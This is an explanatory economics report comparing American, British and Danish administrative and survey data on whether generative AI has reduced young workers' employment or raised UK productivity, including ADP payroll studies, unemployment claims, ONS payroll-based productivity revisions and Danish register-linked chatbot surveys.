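| August 2026, recalculated for the earlier date | July 2025 | Across all firms | 15% |

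The 2025 versions controlled for events at each firm. If a bank loses business and employs 10 per cent fewer young people in every kind of job, the controls remove that fall completely. If it instead employs 20 per cent fewer young programmers and 10 per cent fewer young security guards, only the difference counts. The controls guard against the possibility that young people in exposed jobs simply tend to work for firms that were in trouble anyway. The November 2025 version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used them to estimate its 16 per cent figure.

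By August 2026 the same-firm estimate had weakened. The team had improved how it matches job titles to occupations and had begun filling in missing titles. Under the August 2025 sample rules, the estimated fall for the most exposed group shrank from 11.7 log points, which are close to percentage points at this size, to 5.3, and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The fall for the second most exposed group grew slightly, from 10.5 to 12.8. Under looser rules that let in more firms, the two estimates were 6.8 and 11.3, both statistically significant. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen acknowledge in a summary of the revision, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), that these estimates have become more sensitive to how they set up the calculation.

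The like-for-like estimate rose from 15 to 19 per cent over eleven months, while the version that best excludes other causes got smaller for the occupations where AI should matter most. The across-firm figure may still better describe young people's prospects, because if a firm used AI to reduce all types of entry-level staff, the effect would not show up in a same-firm comparison. But the across-firm figure could also reflect more causes unrelated to AI.

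The gap is also smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the ADP sample grew 13 percentage points less in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed. In the American Community Survey, a large annual household survey by the Census Bureau, the difference was 2 points, with a margin of error that includes zero. The gaps in the two sources are similar in professional services, information and finance, at 23 and 21 points. They differ in education, health care and public administration, where the survey shows young people's employment growing faster in exposed jobs. Part of the discrepancy comes from a change in how the Census Bureau weights its respondents, and without the weights the overall gap in the survey is about 5 points. The ADP finding is therefore fairly secure for white-collar industries, but the 19 per cent figure is probably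 too high for the country as a whole.

### Wage reports without occupations

State agencies pass employers' quarterly wage reports to the Census Bureau, which uses Social Security numbers to link each worker's successive jobs. Because nearly all employers must file, these records can show whether the decline seen in ADP's payroll data also happened at the small and new firms missing from ADP's sample.

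In *You're (not) Hired*, Tucker (2026) used Census tabulations of these records to study workers aged 22 to 24. He compared combinations of industry and state, such as insurance in Ohio, by their AI exposure. After statistical adjustment, employment of this age group fell by 12 per cent in the most exposed fifth of these combinations in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, while it stayed stable in less exposed industries. The main cause was a drop in hires that began immediately and persisted. The pattern appeared in most sectors, although a handful dominate the most exposed fifth. Earnings of young workers in the exposed industries grew slightly more slowly.

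By early 2025 the hiring rate had largely recovered, but only because the workforce it is measured against had shrunk. If an industry with 100 young workers hires 40 a year, its hiring rate is 40 per cent. If it then shrinks to 88 young workers and hires 35 a year, the rate is still about 40 per cent, although the industry is hiring five fewer people a year.

Most of these reports don't list workers' occupations because state agencies don't need them to run unemployment insurance. The agencies use past earnings to decide whether a claimant qualifies and how much to pay. In California, for example, benefits are up to half of previous weekly earnings, with a limit of $450 a week. British payroll filings also omit occupations.

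Measuring AI exposure by industry instead of occupation can understate or overstate its effect on hiring. If every employer cuts the number of young people in exposed jobs by 20 per cent and leaves other jobs alone, an industry in which 70 per cent of young staff have exposed jobs loses 14 per cent of them, and an industry with 30 per cent in exposed jobs loses 6 per cent. The difference between the industries is 8 points, less than half of the true effect. But if software companies hire fewer people because investors have withdrawn, the fall in their hiring of receptionists and caterers is also attributed to AI exposure. Tucker's 12 per cent could therefore understate a larger fall in exposed jobs, or reflect bad years for particular industries.

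Comparing by state as well as by industry helps a little, because the same industry employs different people in different places. *The Bottom Rung*, a think tank post from Policy Gradients, gives the example of oil and gas companies, which rely more on coders and marketers in Texas than in Oklahoma. Its author and a colleague compared each local industry with the same industry in other states and found substantial employment gains where exposure to AI was higher. That contradicts claims of general job losses, but not necessarily Tucker's result, since experienced workers may have gained while beginners lost, as in the ADP sample.

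Another group of Census researchers used degree subjects in place of the missing occupation data. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026) draws on administrative records of college graduates and ranks their subjects by exposure to AI. For the most exposed tenth of subjects, the chance of having a job soon after graduation fell by 5 percentage points after ChatGPT appeared, and first earnings fell by 13 per cent, about as much as for people who graduate into a severe recession. About half of the loss in earnings came from lower pay within the sectors that employ these graduates, and the rest came from graduates moving into lower-paid sectors such as restaurants and retail. The effects shrink as graduates gain experience. Unlike both payroll sources, the study starts from a list of graduates, so it includes those who found no job.

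Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used household survey data and found no significant rise in graduate unemployment in June, July and August 2026 compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. This is partly compatible with the more worrying payroll results, because Fairlie and Wu averaged over all subjects, and unemployment figures count graduates as employed even when they work outside their field, such as a computer science graduate who waits tables.

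### Claims for unemployment benefit

Benefit claims are the fastest official records of job loss, and unlike wage reports, they include the claimant's previous occupation. Two studies based on these claims reach different conclusions about what happened to workers exposed to AI.

Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, used monthly federal reports from January 2015 to October 2025 that count the people still claiming unemployment benefits in each state, by 22 broad occupational groups. They approximated the risk of unemployment by dividing the number of claimants by the number of workers in each group. They also scored each group's exposure to AI, from 0.07 for construction to 0.74 for computing and mathematics.

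The workers most exposed to AI usually have a risk of unemployment 20 to 80 per cent lower than the least exposed. Their advantage grew in 2020 and 2021, when many of them could work from home. It narrowed sharply from early 2022 and vanished in some quarters after 2022. Risk in the most exposed groups began rising months before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and then levelled off. Frank and colleagues considered whether GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that completes lines of code, could explain the early rise. It became publicly available in June 2022, but it would not have affected office administrators, architects and lawyers, whose risk also rose.

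This is good evidence that something other than generative AI weakened the job market for exposed workers in 2022, but weaker evidence about what has happened since. The risk of unemployment was unusually low in early 2022, so some rise was likely anyway, and by the end of the period it was back to about its pre-pandemic level. The federal figures also count everyone still receiving unemployment benefits, so they rise both when more people lose their jobs and when the unemployed take longer to find new ones.

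The California Policy Lab, a research institute at the University of California, works with the state's employment department to count new unemployment insurance claims, which measure job loss alone. Claimants choose their previous job from a detailed list of occupations. In *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California*, Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026) found no statewide increase in claims from occupations exposed to AI up to May 2026. Workers from the most exposed occupations filed 30.3 per cent of claims in 2023–25, against 27.8 per cent in 2017–19, a share they describe as broadly stable.

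Monthly unemployment claims by people with a bachelor's degree in highly exposed occupations rose from about 13,000 in November 2022 to more than 22,000 in July 2023, and were still about 16,000 in May 2026. Claims from exposed occupations also rose by more than half in the San Francisco Bay Area, and they rose steeply in the information and professional services industries. In the same period, technology companies shed many of the staff they had hired during the pandemic, so Hyman and colleagues don't attribute the increases to AI. The average exposure of Bay Area claimants' jobs began to rise several months before ChatGPT's release, which fits the timing Frank and colleagues found.

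To test whether the tracker could detect AI-related layoffs, the team picked six large employers that had announced mass layoffs between March 2024 and April 2025 and publicly linked them to AI. Their workers filed about 100 claims a week before the layoffs. Claims jumped in the week of the layoffs, mostly among people from highly exposed occupations, and about 58 per cent of the people laid off filed within ten weeks. The tracker therefore detects layoffs of exposed workers quickly. The test can't show that AI caused them, because a technology firm that cut the same jobs to save money would produce the same jump.

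### People whom nobody hired

Unemployment claims can stay flat while young people's job prospects worsen sharply. For example, a firm might have ten junior programmers and hire graduates to replace the four who leave each year for better jobs. If one year it gives that work to an AI system instead, it hires nobody without laying anyone off.

| Record | What it contains for the year |
|---|---|
| Payroll files | Junior programmers fall from ten to six |
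| Wage reports | Four fewer hires at the firm |
| Benefit claims | Nothing |

The four workers who left already have other jobs. The four graduates who would have replaced them can't claim unemployment benefits because they have not yet earned enough to qualify. If they take jobs in cafés, wage reports record them as new restaurant hires.

The San Francisco Fed's *Young Workers' Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure* uses household data and finds that young people's employment in exposed occupations fell mainly because fewer of them moved straight into a job from outside the workforce. Layoffs and unemployed people's difficulty finding work played smaller parts. Hyman and colleagues find no disproportionate rise in unemployment claims among the young, and give their low eligibility as one reason. Older people often don't claim either. Beech reports that in some years most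 unemployed Americans did not apply for benefits. Flat claims are therefore compatible with the ADP findings, and would be expected if firms were adjusting by not hiring.

### Other explanations

Studies of these records differ on when young workers' job prospects began to worsen. Frank and colleagues date the change to early 2022, and Tucker dates it to the months right after November 2022. According to the Stanford dashboard, the declines in ADP's data become statistically significant only in 2024 with the fullest set of controls, and the earlier declines are mostly due to causes other than AI.

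A decline in hiring that began well after ChatGPT's release fits AI as the cause better than one that began immediately. Only 3.7 per cent of American firms were using AI in September 2023, according to a Census Bureau paper based on its surveys. Few employers could have replaced beginners with ChatGPT by the winter of 2022, so an instant drop in hiring is more likely to have had another cause. An experiment cited by Frank and colleagues makes it less likely that firms stopped hiring because they expected AI to do the work soon. Employers who saw evidence of what AI can do raised their estimates of how much white-collar work it could automate, but did not change their hiring plans.

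Rising interest rates are the main alternative explanation to AI. The Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, which made borrowing and investment more expensive, and firms that depend on future growth often respond by hiring less. Iscenko and Millet (2026), two Google economists, argue that this was the sharpest tightening in four decades and is the most plausible explanation of the ADP results. A hiring freeze reduces the number of young workers even if none of them leave the firm. If no one joins or leaves for a year, every 25-year-old turns 26 and moves out of the group aged 22 to 25. If the four ages were equally common and no one younger moves up, the group shrinks by a quarter. The group aged 35 to 40 barely changes, because 34-year-olds move into it. In jobs that don't need a degree, 21-year-olds also move up into the youngest group. Jobs exposed to AI more often need a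 degree, so a freeze shrinks their youngest group more.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen respond that they find a similar gap in occupations that rarely require a degree, and among 18- to 21-year-olds, where the arithmetic should matter less. Controlling for how strongly each occupation reacts to interest rates also left their estimated fall for the occupations most exposed to AI unchanged, at about 18 percentage points. This control is weak because it uses data from before 2020 and mostly picks up construction and manufacturing, while the question is what happened to office work.

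Tucker found that AI-exposed industries are not especially sensitive to surprise changes in interest rates. These changes could explain at most a quarter of young workers' relative losses up to mid-2025, and they did not explain the sudden drop in hires.

Frank and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion for benefit claims. The exposed occupations' loss of their advantage closely follows the Federal Reserve's main interest rate. Exposure after ChatGPT seems to have a large effect if their model leaves out interest rates, but explains almost nothing more once the model includes them. Their result is a reason not to treat November 2022 as a clean dividing line. But the rate rose steeply only once in the years they studied, from near zero in early 2022 to above 5 per cent in 2023, and almost anything that worsened in those two years would follow it. The ADP gap kept widening after rates had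 peaked and begun to fall, which is hard to explain by interest rates unless their effects last for years. High interest rates may have caused the layoffs of experienced workers in 2022 and 2023, while something else may since have held back the hiring of beginners.

A related explanation is that companies hired too many people during the pandemic and then corrected the mistake. Using firms with ADP records back to 2018, the Stanford team found that young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020. That gain was gone by November 2022, and relative employment has since fallen about 17 points further. If this were only a correction, the decline should have stopped once the gain was gone. Removing technology firms or computer occupations barely changes the results, so the end of the technology boom can't fully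 explain the decline either.

The same numbers pose a problem for the AI explanation. The 13-point fall between mid-2020 and November 2022 averaged a little over 5 points a year, and the 17-point fall from then until June 2026 averaged a little under 5. The decline continued when one might have expected it to end, but it did not speed up when AI arrived or as AI improved. Either a new cause began just as the old one ended, or a single cause has driven the decline throughout.

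Remote work could also reduce the hiring of beginners, since firms may be less willing to take on people they have to train at a distance. Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler, using online career profiles and job advertisements, found that AI exposure predicted hiring much less well once they accounted for remote work. The Stanford team repeated their calculation with ADP data and found the opposite. The share of beginners among new hires fell as AI exposure rose, and the link grew stronger when they accounted for remote work. The methods were nearly the same, so the difference probably comes from the data, and neither dataset is representative enough to settle the question. Fairlie and Wu found some evidence that graduate unemployment in 2026 was higher where remote work was common.

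The ADP result weakens most when education is taken into account. Controlling for the share of graduates in each occupation halved the estimated fall for the most exposed group, from 18 to 9 percentage points, and left it only marginally significant. In the larger sample of firms with records since 2021, the estimate fell to 6 points and was no longer significant. The reason cannot be determined from the data because exposure and education overlap so much. In every one of the least exposed occupations, at most 35 per cent of workers have a degree. The control may remove part of AI's effect, if AI replaces the kind of knowledge that people learn at college, or it may correct a bias, if the market for graduates weakened for another reason, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic.

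Even perfect controls for other explanations of the decline in young workers' employment would not show who uses AI. A Census study by John Haltiwanger and colleagues compared 14 exposure measures with firms' own reports and found that exposure explains only a modest share of the differences in AI use. The declines in the ADP payroll data are steepest in the states where people use Claude most, at about 19 per cent for young workers in the most exposed occupations, but those states may also have more technology companies. Danish researchers linked surveys of chatbot use to workers' administrative records and found no measurable effect on earnings.

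### How late each source arrives

The private files are the quickest for employment, and state claims are quicker still for layoffs.

| Source | Newest data when published | What it can rule out | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADP files (Brynjolfsson and colleagues) | June 2026, published 12 August 2026 | That the young workers' gap exists only in technology, or comes from dismissals | New firms, most small firms |
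| Wage reports (Tucker) | Mid-2025, published spring 2026 | That young workers merely moved to employers outside ADP's sample | Occupations, independent contractors |
| Federal claims (Frank and colleagues) | October 2025, in a version dated October 2026 | That exposed workers' troubles began only after ChatGPT | People never hired, detailed occupations |
| California claims (Hyman and colleagues) | 30 May 2026, published June 2026 | A statewide surge of layoffs in exposed occupations | People never hired, other states |

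Some of these delays come from the research rather than the records. The Census Bureau publishes its tabulations of wage reports four to six months after the quarter, so Tucker's data were available well before his paper. States send their claims figures to Washington in far less than a year. ADP's figures come quickly, but later versions can change them. The same-firm estimate for the most exposed occupations changed by more than 6 points between August 2025 and August 2026, partly because of better processing of the same files.

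None of the four sources includes freelancers. Beech points to the IRS forms on which American businesses report payments to independent contractors, but these take one to two years to become usable for research, so a collapse in freelance writing or translation in 2026 might not show up in tax data until 2028.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen say the ideal record would cover every employer, arrive often, and include workers' age and occupation. The wage reports that employers file with states come closest, and a growing number of states now ask employers to add job titles, hours worked and the location of the job. Data on hours would also make changes in pay easier to interpret, because most American sources can't distinguish a cut in hourly wages from a cut in working time.

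## British payroll tax data and the dispute over UK productivity

Britain already has monthly payroll data covering nearly every employer. Under Real Time Information (RTI), employers send HMRC a digital file on or before each payday, listing each employee's details, pay and deductions. HMRC's analysts can use the data the next day. According to ONS, which publishes the results jointly with HMRC, a first estimate of the number of employees appears two to three weeks after the month ends. Economists have used these counts to argue that UK productivity is recovering, and some suspect that AI is part of the reason.

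### From paydays to jobs

ONS spreads each payment over the days since the previous one, counts the people with a job on each day, and averages the daily counts over the month. A job that starts on 16 April counts as half a job for April. Counting payments would mislead, because someone paid every Friday receives four payments in some months and five in others.

This method leaves a gap at the end of the month even if every employer files on time. Someone paid on 25 May receives pay for 26 April to 25 May. Their pay for the last six days of May is part of June's payment, which the employer has not yet made when ONS extracts the data in early June. Because of such gaps and some late filing, ONS imputes (fills in with modelled values) about 15 per cent of the data behind the first estimate. A month later, it imputes only 1 to 2 per cent.

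If an existing job has no recorded leaving date, ONS carries the last payment forward and weights it by the probability that the job continues. It estimates that probability from the time since the last payment, how often the job pays and the month of the year. If 97 out of 100 similar jobs continued in the past, 100 such jobs count as 97. New jobs have no earlier payment to carry forward, so ONS scales up the ones already reported, using past patterns of late reporting. If it expects that fewer than 5 per cent of new jobs have been reported, it extrapolates from recent growth instead.

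This approach relies on past behaviour, so the first estimates can be wrong when behaviour changes. In 2021 and early 2022 people left their jobs more often than the historical probabilities implied, and the first estimates were too high. Since July 2022 ONS has adjusted the probabilities to match the latest three months. The first estimate could still miss part of a sudden wave of dismissals, whether or not AI caused it, if employers were slow to report leaving dates.

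### How far the first estimate moves

In 2026 ONS revised three monthly changes in the number of employees as follows:

| Change on previous month | First estimate | A month later | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | −11,000 | +6,000 | +17,000 |
| April 2026 | −100,000 | −53,000 | +47,000 |
| September 2026 | +13,000 | +20,000 | +7,000 |

The January revision, which ONS (2026) reported in March, turned a fall into a rise. The April revision halved a fall that would have been among the year's more alarming figures. ONS (2026) warns that first estimates for the early months of the tax year, which begins on 6 April, are less certain than those for other months.

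ONS publishes the successive estimates for each month in a table called a revision triangle, which can be used to check for bias. ONS analysed revisions up to September 2023 and found that they varied around zero until May 2021, then were consistently downward until June 2022. The bias disappeared after the July 2022 correction, apart from an unusually large revision for April 2023, when the new adjustment overcorrected.

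More recent revisions have mostly been upward. Besides the three in the table, ONS (2024) raised the change for April 2024 from −0.3 to −0.1 per cent, and ONS (2025) raised March 2025 from −0.3 to −0.2. November 2024 and June 2025 both stayed at −0.1. Five of the seven months were revised upward and none downward, which suggests that first estimates now tend to be slightly too low, especially in spring. But seven months out of thirty are too few to be sure, and rounding hides small differences, as with the two January figures, which both round to 0.0 per cent.

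The April revision was less than 0.2 per cent of Britain's 30 million employees, but half as large as the fall of 95,000 that ONS (2026) reports for the year to October 2026. If AI is slowly reducing employment, a single month's figure cannot show it, and the change over a year is much more reliable evidence.

### Two counts of workers

ONS has long calculated labour productivity using hours worked from the Labour Force Survey, which interviews a sample of households. Fewer people answered the survey after the pandemic, and in October 2023 ONS suspended its results because they had become too uncertain. It brought them back with new weights, and in August 2024 it began publishing an experimental productivity measure that takes the number of employees from RTI payroll records and the number of self-employed people from the survey. It multiplies the total by the survey's average hours. Both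 measures use the same output figure.

According to ONS's *Productivity flash estimate and overview, UK* (2026), output per hour in the first quarter of 2026 was 3.5 per cent above its 2019 average on the survey measure and 5.5 per cent above it on the payroll (RTI) measure. In the second quarter the figures were 2.3 and 4.6 per cent. By then output had grown by 7.1 per cent since 2019, while total hours had grown by 4.7 per cent using the survey's count of workers and 2.4 per cent using the payroll count. For the last quarter of 2025, ONS (2026) reported that output per hour had fallen by 0.5 per cent over the year on one measure and risen by 1.6 per cent on the other.

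The gap comes from conflicting counts of how many people have jobs. Barbas, Valero and Van Reenen (2026), in *UK national productivity trends*, found that the survey showed the number of employees rising by 377,000 between the third quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2026, while payroll records showed it falling by 133,000. They trust the payroll count because employers must file payroll records, while households can refuse to answer the survey.

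Improvements to the survey also distort its productivity trend. Suppose 100 workers produce 100 units of output every year. The survey counts all 100 workers in the first year, only 96 in the second because fewer people respond, and all 100 in the third. Measured productivity rises by about 4 per cent and then falls back, although nothing has changed. ONS has boosted the sample and taken other steps to improve responses since January 2024, and it warned that the survey's recent productivity growth was probably too low as a result. *The boom in the denominator* (Du 2026) reports that James Benford, a senior ONS official, pointed out that the missing workers had made productivity growth look too high in the years before 2023.

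In the example, comparing the first year with the third gives the correct result. If the repairs to the real survey were complete, its growth since 2019 should also be roughly right, but a large gap remains. Either the survey already missed some workers in 2019 or the repairs are not the whole explanation. The ONS is still investigating why the survey's count of employees has recently grown faster than the payroll count.

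### What ONS changed in 2026

On 16 June 2026 the ONS advised users to treat the experimental RTI measure as the best estimate of how productivity is changing. Its deputy chief economist explained in a blog post, *How the ONS measures productivity* (Heys, 2026), that survey response was close to pre-pandemic levels again, but the earlier low response still affected year-on-year comparisons.

The advice lasted five months. On 17 November ONS (2026) adopted a "component approach" as its headline measure. It starts from people's usual hours, which it aligns with a separate survey of hours and earnings, and adjusts for overtime, leave, sickness and other absences. It also draws on a survey of employers for the number of jobs. The new figures are higher than either of the old ones:

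| Growth since 2019 | Household survey | RTI-based | Component approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output per hour, first quarter of 2026 | 3.5% | 5.5% | 7.3% |
| Output per worker, third quarter of 2026 | 2.6% | 5.5% | 5.6% |
| Output per hour, third quarter of 2026 | 3.4% | – | 8.8% |

The November figures also include revised estimates of output, so the comparison in the first row is imperfect. In the second row, the RTI and component measures almost agree, which supports the payroll count of workers. The component approach differs mainly in hours. Compared with 2019, it puts average hours per job 3.9 per cent lower and total hours slightly lower.

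The new method also raises growth in earlier years. Du cites research by Josh Martin and Cliodhna Taylor, who estimated that a similar change would add 0.4 percentage points a year to productivity growth between 2010 and 2019. Any test for an acceleration due to AI must therefore compare recent growth with a higher baseline than the old statistics gave.

ONS still uses growth in RTI employment to estimate the latest number of employee jobs, because the employer survey arrives too late for the first estimate of each quarter. The November release covered July to September, a lag of about seven weeks.

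### Is AI part of the rise?

In May 2026, John Van Reenen, an economist at the London School of Economics who has worked with the former Chancellor Rachel Reeves, argued that UK productivity growth had revived. Van Reenen (2026), in *A more productive economy is being delivered under this Labour government*, calculated that output per worker had grown by 1.6 per cent a year since the third quarter of 2024, compared with less than 0.3 per cent a year in the previous decade. He gave the government's policies much of the credit but accepted that they take time to work, and suggested that Britain might also be seeing "the first macro-economic flowers of the AI boom". He cited as evidence that productivity had grown fastest in high-tech sectors such as information and communication, but he did not estimate how much AI had contributed.

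Thomas Aubrey (2026), in *Is AI observable in the UK productivity statistics?*, written for the Bennett School of Public Policy at Cambridge, found that professional and scientific services, finance, and information and communication together added two percentage points to productivity growth between 2019 and 2025, with information and communication adding the most. Aubrey thought the policy explanation was weak, since extra public investment was only about £10 billion and the government's planning act came into force only in December 2025.

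The two fastest-growing industries in that sector were information services, which includes data centres, and telecommunications. Aubrey found Van Reenen's suggestion plausible for information services. Much of the growth in telecommunications, however, comes from a new deflator that ONS introduced in 2022, which gives more weight to the falling price of mobile and broadband data. The deflator has dropped by 21 per cent since 2019, so a telecoms company with unchanged revenue would appear to sell about 27 per cent more. Customers do get more data for their money, but this is not evidence of AI.

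Aubrey had to use sector figures based on the household survey. In September he built his own from payroll records, adding the survey's average hours, second jobs and self-employment. In *From data to knowledge*, Aubrey (2026) found that productivity within the private sector grew by 6.8 per cent between early 2019 and early 2026. He attributed only 1.5 points of the whole economy's 5.6 per cent growth to the private sector, because its share of the workforce had shrunk. The public sector's share had risen from 23.8 to 26.8 per cent, and its prices had risen faster than other prices. Aubrey concluded that the growth since 2019 did not reflect any transformation of the economy's productive capacity.

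That conclusion depends heavily on his method, which adds the output of any workers a sector gains to that sector's contribution and subtracts the output of any it loses. In the hypothetical economy below, prices stay constant, three workers move to the public sector, and output per worker rises by 8 per cent in the private sector but does not change in the public sector.

| Sector | Workers before | Output before | Workers after | Output after | Credited growth |
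|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private | 76 | 76 | 73 | 78.8 | +2.8 |
| Public | 24 | 24 | 27 | 27.0 | +3.0 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 100 | 105.8 | +5.8 |

The public sector receives more than half the credit, although all the improvement happened in the private sector. Without the move, output would have grown slightly more, by 6.1 per cent. Aubrey's figures are therefore compatible with real gains in private firms. For the year to early 2026, when few workers moved between the two sectors, he attributes more than half of the growth to the private sector and thinks genuine improvement may have begun.

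The Resolution Foundation, a think tank that studies living standards, also found that the improvement was real but was more doubtful that AI had caused it. Hunsaker and Pittaway (2026), in *The Macroeconomic Policy Outlook*, used tax data to estimate that output per hour grew by 1.1 per cent a year in the two years to mid-2026, after falling by 0.7 per cent a year in the previous two. Twelve of 19 sectors contributed. Information and communication added the most, 0.5 points a year, but it had already added 0.4 points a year in 2016–19, before generative AI was on the market. Among firms with at least ten employees, 46 per cent used AI in June 2026, but only 4.6 per cent used it extensively, and 17 per cent of businesses reported that AI had raised their revenue per employee over the past three years. Hunsaker and Pittaway called it premature to credit AI with the improvement.

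Comparing industries gives slightly more evidence that AI is raising productivity. *Is artificial intelligence making us more productive?* (Batten, 2026), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, compares each industry's contribution to productivity growth in 2023–25 with its contribution in 2010–19. Industries in which more firms used AI tended to improve more. If there were no real link, a pattern at least this strong would appear by chance about one time in fifteen, and AI use accounted for only a tenth of the differences between industries. Batten presents the link only as a correlation. Finance, which uses AI heavily, made a negative contribution. Computer programming and consultancy, which includes many firms that build AI products, raised its contribution from 0.01 to 0.10 percentage points a year. This resembles the early computer boom, when computer makers improved before most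 computer users did. The ONS won't publish industry figures using the component approach until March 2027.

### What a better headcount leaves open

According to Hunsaker and Pittaway, slower growth in hours worked explains 77 per cent of the improvement in productivity growth, and faster growth in output explains the rest. This pattern could appear because firms used AI to produce the same output with fewer people, because higher payroll taxes and minimum wages discouraged hiring, or because weak firms closed. Hunsaker and Pittaway found that workers moving between industries explained almost none of the improvement, but Du objects that their test cannot detect moves between firms in the same industry.

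Suppose two call centres each employ 50 people. Staff at the better one handle 60 calls a day each and staff at the weaker one 40, an average of 50. The weaker one closes, and the better one hires 30 of its staff, who learn to work at the same pace. The industry now handles 4,800 calls a day with 80 people, and its output per worker has risen by 20 per cent. Its employment and output would be the same if both centres had stayed open and adopted an AI tool that let 80 people handle 4,800 calls. Payroll files identify the employer, so researchers who linked them to firms' output could tell a closure from an improvement, but they would still need to know which firms used AI.

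RTI also does not record working hours. HMRC had planned to make employers report them but abandoned the idea, so every hours figure still depends on surveys. On the RTI-based measure, output per worker grew by 1.4 per cent in the year to the second quarter of 2026, but output per hour grew by 0.7 per cent. Van Reenen's 1.6 per cent a year is growth in output per worker.

RTI does not record occupations, so nobody can tell from it whether the jobs being lost are ones that AI could do. In the year to October 2026, the number of employees aged 25 to 34 fell by 151,000, which might reflect AI, a smaller population of that age or weak hiring in general. Administrative and support services gained 52,000 employees over the same year. That sector includes office services that Batten considers highly exposed to AI, but also cleaners and security guards. RTI assigns each large company to the industry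 in which it has most employees, so programmers at a supermarket chain count as retail workers.

The payroll data also leave out self-employed people. Hunsaker and Pittaway use tax returns to count 3.8 million of them, about 11 per cent of all workers, but the latest returns available were for 2023–24. They use the same number for later quarters, so their measure would miss any loss of freelance work to AI since then.

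The output estimates have a related weakness, because ONS estimates each sector's value added for recent quarters from its turnover. The hypothetical firm that replaced staff with an AI service while its sales stayed at 100 would still appear to have value added of 60, when the correct figure is 50. Measured productivity in its industry would rise too much until ONS had data on what firms bought.

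## Danish registers, and earlier studies of robots in customs and tax files

Neither the American nor the British payroll data show which employers use AI, so they can't show whether jobs disappear at those employers in particular. Economists can find out by joining two sets of records. Surveys, customs declarations or company accounts identify the adopters of a technology, and a register built from tax filings tracks jobs and pay for the same people or firms before and after adoption. Both sets must carry the same identity number for each person or firm.

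Researchers then usually subtract the change among non-adopters from the change among adopters, a method called difference-in-differences. If adopters' pay rises by 6 per cent and non-adopters' by 5, the estimated effect is about 1 per cent. The method removes any fixed advantage adopters had. It assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, and that adoption did not affect the non-adopters.

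### Chatbots in 11 Danish occupations

Denmark has unusually good records for studying AI's effects on the economy. Since 2008, its tax authority has compiled a monthly register of earnings, hours, occupation and industry for every job. Statistics Denmark can also send surveys to every Dane's digital mailbox.

Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, linked survey answers to Danish registers to study 11 occupations in which chatbots could speed up at least one task, including accountants, journalists, office clerks, software developers and teachers. They invited 115,000 workers to take part in late 2023 and again in late 2024. They chose workplaces at random and invited the staff in the relevant occupation, so that they could compare whole workplaces as well as individuals. In 2024 they obtained 24,796 complete answers that they could link to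 the register, from about 7,000 workplaces and 22 per cent of the people invited. To check whether willing respondents differed from the rest, they offered larger prizes to randomly chosen groups. These raised the response rate by two or three percentage points but hardly changed the share who reported using chatbots.

Employers set different chatbot policies for similar workers. About 43 per cent encouraged use, 21 per cent allowed it and 6 per cent banned it. Within an occupation, a firm's size, age and productivity explained very little of its choice, so some of the non-adopters should be a fair comparison group.

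The first version of the study followed workers to June 2024 and found no effect on earnings or hours, with margins of error that ruled out an average effect larger than 1 per cent. Users reported that chatbots saved them 2.8 per cent of their working time, so the study would have detected a matching rise in pay. Humlum and Vestergaard estimated that only 3 to 7 per cent of the gain reached workers' earnings.

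The latest version, retitled *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard 2026), extends the data to December 2024 and rules out effects larger than 2 per cent. Chatbot users whose employers encouraged them earned about 9 per cent more than similar workers who neither used chatbots nor received encouragement. A survey alone might have credited chatbots with the difference, but the register shows that these users already earned more before ChatGPT existed. Even people who used chatbots daily, or who reported saving more than an hour a day, had no extra rise in pay. Estimates for single occupations are much less precise. Those in the first version generally ruled out only changes above 6 per cent, so a moderate effect on software developers alone could have gone unnoticed.

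Most users who saved time spent it on other tasks, which doesn't show up in tax records. The only change that did show up was in occupations. By December 2024, users were working more hours than non-users in their latest occupation, by about 4 per cent of a full-time job, because more of them had recently moved into it. Chatbots may have helped them move, or people new to an occupation may find chatbots more useful. Users who changed occupation saw their earnings grow 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes, but many people get a raise when they change jobs, whether or not they use a chatbot.

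### The fall in young workers' jobs

Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds also fell in several of the Danish occupations, including software development, law and marketing, much as it did in the American payroll files. Their share of jobs in the 11 occupations was about 8 per cent in October 2022 and fell by about 0.6 percentage points over the next two years. Humlum and Vestergaard found no larger fall at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others, and could rule out an extra fall of more than a third of a point. Those workplaces are 43 per cent of the total, so encouragement explains at most 0.14 of the 0.6 points, or a little under a quarter.

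Something else, such as higher interest rates, may have reduced the hiring of young people everywhere. But the limit of a quarter holds only if chatbots left hiring unchanged at workplaces without such a policy, and one reason to doubt this is that workers there used chatbots too. Even where employers offered no encouragement, tools or training, 41 per cent of workers had tried a chatbot at work and 7 per cent used one daily, compared with 18 per cent where employers only encouraged it. The study therefore compares heavier use with lighter use, and would miss part of any effect.

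Employers might also hold back on hiring because they expect AI to do the work soon. If every employer cut its junior staff by 10 per cent for that reason, a comparison of adopters and non-adopters would show no difference. Economists call such a shared effect the "missing intercept", because the comparison cancels it out. Humlum and Vestergaard argue that it is small, since 99.5 per cent of non-users report no effect on their earnings and the 11 occupations have kept a stable 20 per cent share of all hours worked in Denmark. Neither fact is strong evidence about beginners, because everyone in the survey had a job and workers under 26 are too few to change the total much.

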